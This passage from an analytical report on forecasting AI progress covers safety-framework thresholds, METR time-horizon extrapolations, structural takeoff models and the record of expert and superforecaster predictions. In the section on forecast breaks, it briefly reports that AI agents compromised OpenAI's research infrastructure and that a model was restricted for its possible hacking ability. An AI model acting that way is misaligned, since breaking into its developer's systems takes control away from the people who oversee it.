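Other thresholds concern how much of AI research AI can do. Sarma and colleagues suggest that once agents can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or once AI has largely automated more than half of AI research, governments should rethink any plans that assume slow progress. The second condition is harder to check, because the share depends on whether we count tasks, hours or computing power. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all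 its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so people will have to judge when the threshold has been reached.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal, and it kept the March 2028 date for the second.

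OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In its records, agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict the claim, since human interns need help too. However, the definition sets no success rate or limit on help, so an outsider would have struggled to show that OpenAI had missed its goal. The same could happen in March 2028, since OpenAI describes the automated researcher only as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision.

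### Turning a safety framework into a test

In their safety frameworks, AI companies set thresholds, which are levels of danger at which they promise stronger protection. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared how three companies word their thresholds and tried to turn that wording into tests that outsiders could run. These are the thresholds for automated AI research.

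| Company | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth |
| OpenAI | For several months, a new generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress accelerates "substantially" compared with historical rates |

The first two imply the same amount of extra progress if "several months" means three. A year at double speed brings one extra year of progress, and so do three months at five times the old speed, which bring 15 months of progress instead of three. OpenAI's version requires this gain in a shorter period, so it takes more advanced AI to reach it. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose it as a minimum that all three companies could accept.

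Their test uses scores on a capability index such as the ECI. If C is a model's score and t its release date, a company's recent rate of progress is

r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old)

The company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times its earlier rate and the two models came out at least three months apart. The earlier rate has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024. If the company kept updating that rate, a steady acceleration would raise it too and might never count as a crossing.

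They tried the test on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two months before, so they compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and was 134 days older:

(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

Anthropic gained 16 points in more than four months, about 2.7 times its earlier rate of 16.4 points a year. That is well short of the fivefold threshold, which would have required about 20 points in three months.

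Anyone with the scores can repeat the test. But it detects a speed-up late, because a model's score reflects progress made before the model could help with research. A company could also delay a release to stay under the limit, and the test doesn't establish that AI caused the speed-up. The test is also much more lenient than the strictest framework. Anthropic accepted in November that it had met its own threshold, when METR estimated its progress at about twice the old pace.

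For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues start from expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm from each success. Suppose 1,000 attacks a year each have a 2% chance of causing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the chance to 3%, expected damage rises to $60 million, and $40 million of that is due to AI. They propose a provisional limit for cyberattacks but none for biology. No single biology test is hard enough for current models, accepted across companies and broad enough to cover every step of an attack. Without such a test, nobody can forecast when AI will cross a threshold for biology.

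### Extending the time-horizon trend

Thresholds of task length are much easier to forecast, because METR's horizons provide a trend to extend:

doublings needed = log2(target horizon / current horizon)

forecast date = starting date + doublings needed × doubling time

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours when it came out on 5 February 2026. A working month is 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, so reaching it would take 3.8 doublings. The table uses METR's three doubling times, which come from models released since 2024, 2023 and 2019.

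| Threshold at 50% success | Doublings from 12 hours | At 89 days each | At 131 days each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week (40 hours) | 1.7 | July 2026 | September 2026 | January 2027 |
| Month (167 hours) | 3.8 | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| Year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | November 2027 | September 2028 | January 2030 |

The choice of trend changes the forecast date by 13 months for the month threshold and by 26 months for the year threshold. The date also depends on the starting point, and METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, agents would reach the month threshold in July 2026 if the true figure was 66 hours, and in late November 2027 if it was 5. Starting from METR's estimate for Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours in April, the forecast is again June 2027.

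### Higher success rates and ordinary work

If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, agents would reach a one-month horizon at 80% success in about September 2028, 15 months later than at 50% success. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was a little over one hour, which is more than seven doublings short of a month.

The forecast also depends on who would need a month to do the task. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on some of METR's programming jobs, so a task that METR counts as a month long could take an experienced maintainer only 9 to 33 hours. Agents need another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings to do a job that would take the maintainer a whole month, which moves the 50% date from June 2027 to between April and December 2028. The adjustment should be smaller for a new project, where nobody has years of experience with the code.

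Agents may have far longer time horizons on some kinds of work than METR's average. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) forecasts that by the end of 2026 agents will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The 90% horizon on such tasks would be more like hours or days. If that is right, agents will have passed the month threshold on these tasks at a 50% success rate but will still be well short of it at 90%.

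Malo and colleagues fitted lines to the horizons of frontier models and extended them to each threshold.

| Threshold | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Week at 50% success | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Month at 50% success | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Month at 80% success | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Year at 80% success | January 2030 | August 2032 |

Their month threshold at 50% comes three months later than the June 2027 date above, even though their doubling time of 129 days is almost the same, because they start from the fitted line, which reaches 12 hours in about May 2026, and Opus 4.6 was ahead of that line. The longer trend reaches 12 hours around the start of 2027, and Opus 4.6 was almost a year ahead of it, so the dates in the last column are probably too late.

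Malo and colleagues also tested this kind of forecast on past data. They fitted a line only to frontier models from before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed Claude Code, and compared it with the eight frontier models that followed. All eight had longer 50% horizons than the line predicted, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times as long as predicted, an error of almost two doublings. If the current forecast is off by the same amount in the same direction, agents would reach the month threshold in about January 2027 instead of September 2027.

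The check covers only one period, when reasoning models had just made the trend steeper, so the next error could go the other way. Still, it is a good reason to distrust narrow ranges. Malo and colleagues give April 2027 to February 2028 for the month threshold, but this range accounts only for how the choice of models changes the line, not for the choice of tasks or a possible bend in the trend. They call their dates an extrapolation, not a forecast of when customers will stop buying software. Even the first date is hard to check, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours on its version 1.1 tasks unreliable.

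### Forecasting from computing power and other models' scores

An older approach bases forecasts on computing power, a cause of improvement, rather than on a trend over time, which doesn't explain why models improve. Forecasters estimate how much computing power future models will get, then use the scores of existing models, including small ones, to predict what the future ones should achieve.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six versions of this approach. Three started from training computation and three from the release date, which partly stands in for it. Some predicted benchmark scores directly. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a model's Elo rating, based on votes at Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), or a single number that summarises its scores on several benchmarks. With a release date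 and an Elo rating, the two steps are

rating = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e × rating + f)))

The first line uses only frontier models. The second uses all the models, so weaker ones help show how scores rise with ability. Suppose the best rating is 1,300 and rises by 120 points a year. Suppose also that a rating of 1,400 means a score of 50% on some benchmark, and that e is 1/80. The best score is then 22% now, 56% in a year and 85% in two years.

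The researchers tested the six methods on 38 models by fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Intermediate step | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Summary of benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

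The two best methods started from a model's release date. This makes sense because algorithms improve, so a newer model can do more with the same computing power. Release dates are also public, whereas companies now rarely disclose how much computation they use for training. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so forecasts a year ahead probably have larger errors than the tests showed.

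Pimpale and colleagues used the date and the Elo rating to forecast three agent benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, they predicted that by January 2026 agents would score 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available one. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the higher forecast was about six points too high. Leading models were already scoring above 70% with a minimal scaffold, so the lower forecast was more than 15 points too low.

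The forecast for the best agents was therefore quite good, but the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds closed much faster than expected. When the researchers made their forecast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. They expected agents to reach 90% in March 2026 with elaborate scaffolds and almost two years later with simple ones. They had warned that reasoning models might beat the forecast, because nearly all their data came from models not trained to reason.

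Their forecast for RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, was much less precise. They expected agents to match human experts in about December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Although the method was well tested, data from only eight models was too little for a more precise forecast.

### Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Unlike these methods, structural models include AI's contribution to building better AI. They describe how researchers, computing power and AI assistance produce progress, then calculate how each affects the others over time.

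Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, covers the whole economy. It starts with a requirement for full automation, which researchers derive from estimates of how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain. Progress towards that requirement depends on

effective compute = training computing power × software efficiency

In GATE, AI takes over a rising share of tasks as effective compute grows. This raises output, and investors put some of the extra income into chips and research, which raises effective compute again. GATE calculates investment from expected returns, while the other two models below take the growth of computing power as given. GATE also includes adjustment costs, so investors can't build all the data centres they want at once.

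*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that GATE's median settings give a date of 2034 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the tasks people can. This date depends heavily on how much effective compute full automation is assumed to require. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a requirement 100 times higher delays AGI by about two years, and brain-based estimates of the requirement vary by far more than a factor of 100. Tom Davidson's takeoff model works similarly and put AGI in 2040 when he built it. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, it gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

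The AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, originally based its forecasts on METR's time horizons instead of the brain. The forecasters choose the time horizon an Automated Coder would need and calculate how much effective compute that would require. The model then simulates how quickly effective compute grows as AI takes over more of the coding. In later stages of the simulation, AI also improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until it can replace all human AI researchers.

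The most sensitive setting in this version is whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last. If the first takes 131 days and each of the others takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

131 / 0.1 = 1,310 days

The horizon would become infinite in about three and a half years, meaning only that agents would do at least as well as people on tasks of any length. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, instead of 10%, this would take over seven years, and with a constant doubling time it would never happen. Past data can hardly distinguish between these cases. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa noted that changing this setting alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

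Two of the model's creators, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, use the same equations but give different dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. Both had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Lifland said that, apart from the model's settings, their biggest difference was probably in their intuitions about how fast coding agents are improving.

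Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extends AI companies' revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters' favourite uses the speed-up AI gives to programmers inside AI companies. In its simplest form, it assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially:

months left = doubling time × log2((speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up now − 1))

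Kokotajlo estimated that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. With these estimates, the formula gives 21 months until an Automated Coder. The next table keeps the 20-fold target and varies the current speed-up and the doubling time.

| Speed-up now | Basis | Months left if the gain doubles every 5 months | Months left if it doubles every 3.5 months |
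|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | METR's late-2025 trial, newly recruited programmers | 44 | 31 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 | 15 |
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff survey, spring 2026 | 13 | 9 |

The range from 9 to 44 months comes mostly from disagreement about how much AI helps today. Both ends are doubtful, because METR thinks its trial understated the gain and staff surveys probably overstate it. The doubling time is also weakly supported, since it relies partly on comparing two Anthropic surveys that measured different things. One gave the median answer of heavy Claude Code users, and the other gave an average for a different group.

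All three methods gave the forecasters similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made them somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest support for those dates, because the forecasters chose many of the settings by judgement. They acknowledge they may have favoured numbers that fit their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple speed-up formula before he chose his settings for the full version. Another forecaster got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model and lowered it to 60% to allow for factors the model leaves out.

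### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa built a version with eight to see which conclusions survived. Its two main equations are

yearly gain in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, C is computing power, L is human labour and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises beyond that. The exponents α and ζ measure how much extra labour and computing power help. As in Cunningham and colleagues' equation, β measures how quickly easy ideas run out.

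People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when a fraction f of tasks is automated, human effort on each remaining task rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − f). People get twice as much done at 50% automation and 100 times as much at 99%. Automation never reaches 100% in this model, and plenty of one kind of work can't make up for a shortage of another. Kwa chose both assumptions to be conservative. He also left out any tendency for time horizons to grow faster than exponentially.

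We can roughly reproduce the result by hand. Kwa assumed AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. If the share was 35%, and v is in the middle of his range, reaching 99% takes about 2.8 million times as much effective compute. Software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI would reach 99% after 5.8 years, in late 2031. In the full model, computing power grows more slowly after 2029, while automation speeds up research. The full model's median date, as of February 2026, is around mid-2032.

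The date is most sensitive to v and β. The median is delayed to about 2036 if moving from 50% to 73% automation takes 37 times as much effective compute, which is towards the slow end of Kwa's range. The median is 2034 if β is 0.9, which means that new ideas become much harder to find. The split between labour and computing power matters less because both are growing quickly.

| Model | Main inputs | Most sensitive assumption | Latest output |
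|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | Investment, computing power, software efficiency | Effective compute needed for full automation | AGI in 2034 at median settings |
| AI Futures Model | Time horizons, programmers' speed-up or revenue, plus computing power and staff | Whether horizon doublings get faster, or how much AI speeds up coding now | Automated Coder by January 2030: 70% from the model, 60% after one forecaster's adjustment |
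| METR's simpler model | Staff, computing power, software efficiency, current share of automation | How quickly better models automate more tasks, and how fast ideas get harder to find | 99% automation of AI research in about 2032 |

These dates are for different milestones, so they don't directly conflict. An Automated Coder replaces programmers, but people could still choose the experiments. AI could automate 99% of AI research and still fall short of AGI in fields such as law or medicine. The simpler model is useful mainly because it gives a date in the early 2030s without assuming full automation or ever-faster doublings. But Kwa built it in about 15 hours and calls its settings educated guesses, so the exact year means little.

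### Breaks that forecasters put in by hand

All these methods assume that progress will follow a continuous curve. In a structural model, feedback can speed progress up and diminishing returns can slow it down, but only as the equations allow. The forecaster has to add any more abrupt change. Kwa made the growth of computing power slow after 2029, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters decided how much faster each doubling should be than the last. These models would not have produced the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 unless a forecaster had added it.

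Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless AI progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. Those are large exceptions, and we can't work out from the equations how likely either is. The AI Futures Project now states that it assumes in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, without obstacles such as government intervention.

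Companies have already slowed some of their work. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted GPT-6 Astra further because of the model's possible hacking ability. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Restricting one model may therefore delay agents reaching a threshold by less time than the restriction lasts, if researchers can learn something useful from other models in the meantime.

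Forecasters also struggle to learn from past errors. Kwa doubts that anyone can test his model on earlier data, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025. Sarma and colleagues find that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show which methods are reliable. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time for sudden changes, since yearly reviews could be too slow.

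## Forecasts by experts and forecasters, and how they turned out

Many settings in structural models come from the judgement of the people who build them. Researchers can also forecast without a model, by asking people when they expect something to happen. They have done this for years, so we can now check a fair number of the answers.

### Ways of asking

The largest one-time surveys of AI researchers reach thousands of authors, most of whom don't forecast regularly. A panel answers questions repeatedly, so it can show when people change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which gets new questions every month. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,022 members of the public answered one set in August and September 2025.

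A tournament scores each forecast once the outcome is known. For yes-or-no questions, a common rule is the Brier score:

score = (p − x)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The lowest score wins. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance gets her best expected score, 0.21, by saying 30%. If she says 10%, her expected score is 0.25. Platforms such as Metaculus combine forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, and prediction markets let people bet money.

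Combining forecasts usually makes them more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, in which the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

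### What experts expect of agents

In a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's time horizon at 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median answers.

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year an AI reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
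| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was nearly as high as the year-end forecasts.

The experts' two answers also imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about 1.2 doublings, and they allowed at least three years for it. If the longest horizon grew from Mythos Preview's at METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, it would reach eight hours by about October 2026. Some experts may have expected METR to run out of suitable tasks, but 2030 still looks much too late for an eight-hour horizon.

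Experts disagree widely about how fast AI capabilities will spread. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Nearly all the forecasts were for far slower progress than heads of AI companies have warned of.

### How wording changes the answer

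In the same LEAP round, the headline median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2050. AGI was defined as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

The median date of 2050 is conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts' conditional chance was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median is closer to 2057.

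Surveys of AI researchers show even larger effects, such as the 69-year gap between their dates for machines that outperform people at every task and for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues add that answers about the same milestone can differ by 10 to 15 years depending on how the question is asked, for example whether it asks for the year when the chance reaches 50% or for the chance by a given year. The median date for machines that outperform people also moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart.

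Even the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, has misreported one of its questions. The question asked panelists to predict how the panel would later vote on the speed of AI progress, not how probable each speed was. Someone who expects a quarter of the panel to vote for "rapid progress" may be almost certain that it will lose the vote. The institute corrected its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Another objection, in the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s*, is that the question offered only slow, moderate and rapid progress, so anyone who expected less progress than in the slow scenario had to choose it anyway.

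The outcome can be ambiguous too. In 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven famous mathematical problems. Some panelists thought a 2027 date almost impossible because the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. Others were forecasting the proof itself. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, in November 2026, fits the second reading. According to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, the institute wrote its rules before AI could do such work, so it has not decided whether he can have the prize.

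### The record so far

The table includes forecasts that were too slow and forecasts that were too fast. Time horizons are at 50% success.

| Made in | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Contest run by Jacob Steinhardt: a best score of 12.7% on MATH in June 2022 | 50.3% |
| August 2021 | Same contest: a best score of 57.1% on MMLU in June 2022 | 67.5% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters: 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI reached it in July 2025 |
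| January 2025 | Sam Altman: agents may "join the workforce" that year and change companies' output | Few firms used agents at scale |
| Start of 2025 | Median of 421 forecasters: 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year | 80.9% |
| Start of 2025 | Same forecasters: $16 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.4 billion |
| Early 2025 | Economists: AI would cut the time per task by 39% in METR's trial with programmers | Tasks took 19% longer |
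| March 2025 | Dario Amodei: AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | Not across the industry |
| Late 2025 | METR staff: 68% chance of a time horizon above 16 hours by the end of 2026, 29% of one above 32 hours | At least 16 hours in April; 32 hours is beyond what METR's tasks can measure |
| January 2026 | Ajeya Cotra: 24 hours at the end of 2026 | 12 hours in February, at least 16 in April |
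| February 2026 | Metaculus: AI would pass professional forecasters by mid-2027 | AI won a major tournament in September 2026 |
| Spring 2026 | Time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 for models that answer without written reasoning | Roughly 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026 |
| For 2026 | Ryan Greenblatt: AI speeds up AI research 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 2 times at Anthropic from all causes, with AI the main one |

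### Forecasts that were too slow

Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict how AI would score on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the MMLU exam questions. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected about 52% in 2025, but AI passed 50% in 2022. In a second contest, which covered scores for June 2023, Steinhardt's forecasts and the combined forecasts on Metaculus were well calibrated, while superforecasters did worse.

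The 2022 tournament went much the same way. Superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to the actual results on MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY and the Olympiad, and AI experts gave 24.6%. The four results weren't independent, since faster progress in language models would raise all four scores, so the superforecasters made something closer to one big mistake than four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' would put it at 1 in 500.

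More recent forecasters have known about the trend and still underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. Her median was already above the long-run trend, which implied slightly under 20 hours. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks, those over eight hours, at least once, and she now guessed that the year-end time horizon would be over 100 hours.

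We can't properly score either of her forecasts. METR's highest estimate is "at least 16 hours", for a model announced in April. If the 131-day trend held, 16 hours would become about 66 by the end of December, which is above her January range but is an extrapolation. METR's staff anticipated that this problem might arise. In the informal poll of about a dozen respondents that produced the 68% and 29% in the table, they gave only about a 60% chance that METR would have a usable figure.

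The forecast for answers without written reasoning missed more clearly, though by an uncertain amount. GPT-5.5 had managed about 3 minutes in the spring. GPT-6 Astra got at least 98% on 10 of the 37 test sets, which left too few hard questions to determine its limit. The ordinary calculation on the short-answer sets gave two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the sets that were too easy gave 9 minutes. All these figures for Astra are above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

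Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Zvi. That was probably too low, since METR's central estimate is well above it. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that gain, its own contribution would be 1.24 times, which is within Greenblatt's range.

Greenblatt has described another forecast he got wrong. He expected time horizons on easy-to-check programming tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but Redwood Research now estimates that they are around 20 times as long. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, horizons are a third to a half as long as on METR's.

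Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027, a date that was probably most of a year too late. On 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Cup is open to anyone, so winning it isn't the same as beating the professionals. But the Forecasting Research Institute had also found in July that AI was level with superforecasters.

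### Forecasts that were too fast

Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "materially change the output of companies" that year, but McKinsey's 2025 survey found few firms using them at scale.

Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. In July 2026, only 10% of American workers who design software or computer systems had AI do most or all of that work. His forecast was much closer for Anthropic, his own company, where Claude now writes most of the code. People who run AI companies are surrounded by the heaviest users of AI, which may lead them to expect everyone else to catch up quickly.

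Outside experts made a similar mistake. Before METR's first trial with programmers, economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. Instead, AI slowed the programmers down. The experts probably knew how well the models did on benchmarks and underestimated how different the programmers' own projects would be.

Some very fast forecasts have not yet reached their deadlines. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI", meaning systems of roughly Nobel-level ability across many fields, by late 2026 or early 2027, which is only months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make this prediction precise enough to test and judged it unlikely. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research without humans by the end of 2026. That now looks very unlikely, since AI still can't build its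 successor without people, but if it doesn't happen, that alone won't show that 10% was too high.

### AI 2027 and its authors

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding early in 2027 and develops into superintelligence by the end of that year. Its predictions were specific enough to check against actual progress, and an outside review that autumn, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that those for mid-2025 had come true about a month late.

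Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), the scenario's creators, judged it more harshly in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimating that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They compared actual progress on each measure with the progress predicted in the scenario. The most surprising miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.

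Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The forecasters also correctly predicted that personal agents would struggle to get widespread use in 2025. But AI's speed-up of software research was well behind their prediction, mainly because they had overestimated how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario.

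In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. They no longer counted some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and therefore the SWE-bench miss, which may account for part of the increase. Their biggest error was expecting the public to worry more about AI than it did. They also found no sign of the merger of China's AI projects that the scenario described.

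Their own dates have moved a lot. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (January 2026), citing the Guardian, reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, with superintelligence around 2034. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland was very uncertain, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070.

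Five days after METR published its report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This milestone is harder than the Automated Coder because a company would choose such an AI over the world's best human research team. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. By contrast, LEAP's median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, assuming it arrives this century.

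The forecasters estimated from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of this had been less than 4%. They therefore kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure, which gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

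A large surprise is a good reason to change a forecast, but the new dates rest heavily on one report whose best evidence is not public. METR's own estimate of the total speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, so the surprise could be modest or enormous. The February date is especially weak because it comes from a small and unusual part of a model that had just failed. The same people moved their forecast from 2027 to the early 2030s and back within 20 months, so their next change could easily be to a later date.

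### Are benchmarks underestimated and deployment overestimated?

This common summary of the record is partly right. The 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025 are a good test of it because they answered both kinds of question. Most were early in their careers, and half of the group expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

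| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

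Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high, so the large underestimates of 2021 and 2022 did not continue on every benchmark. The Cybench forecast missed partly because some forecasters wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

Revenue doesn't fit the pattern. It was nearly double the forecast, even though these forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI progress. Many had assumed it would grow two- to threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure. Spending on AI grew faster than expected in the same year that agents spread through firms more slowly than Altman had hoped. A firm can buy AI long before changing how it works, so revenue is a better measure of demand than of changed output.

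The 2022 tournament suggests that people also overestimate how quickly other technologies spread. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and climate experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

### Which forecasts people remember

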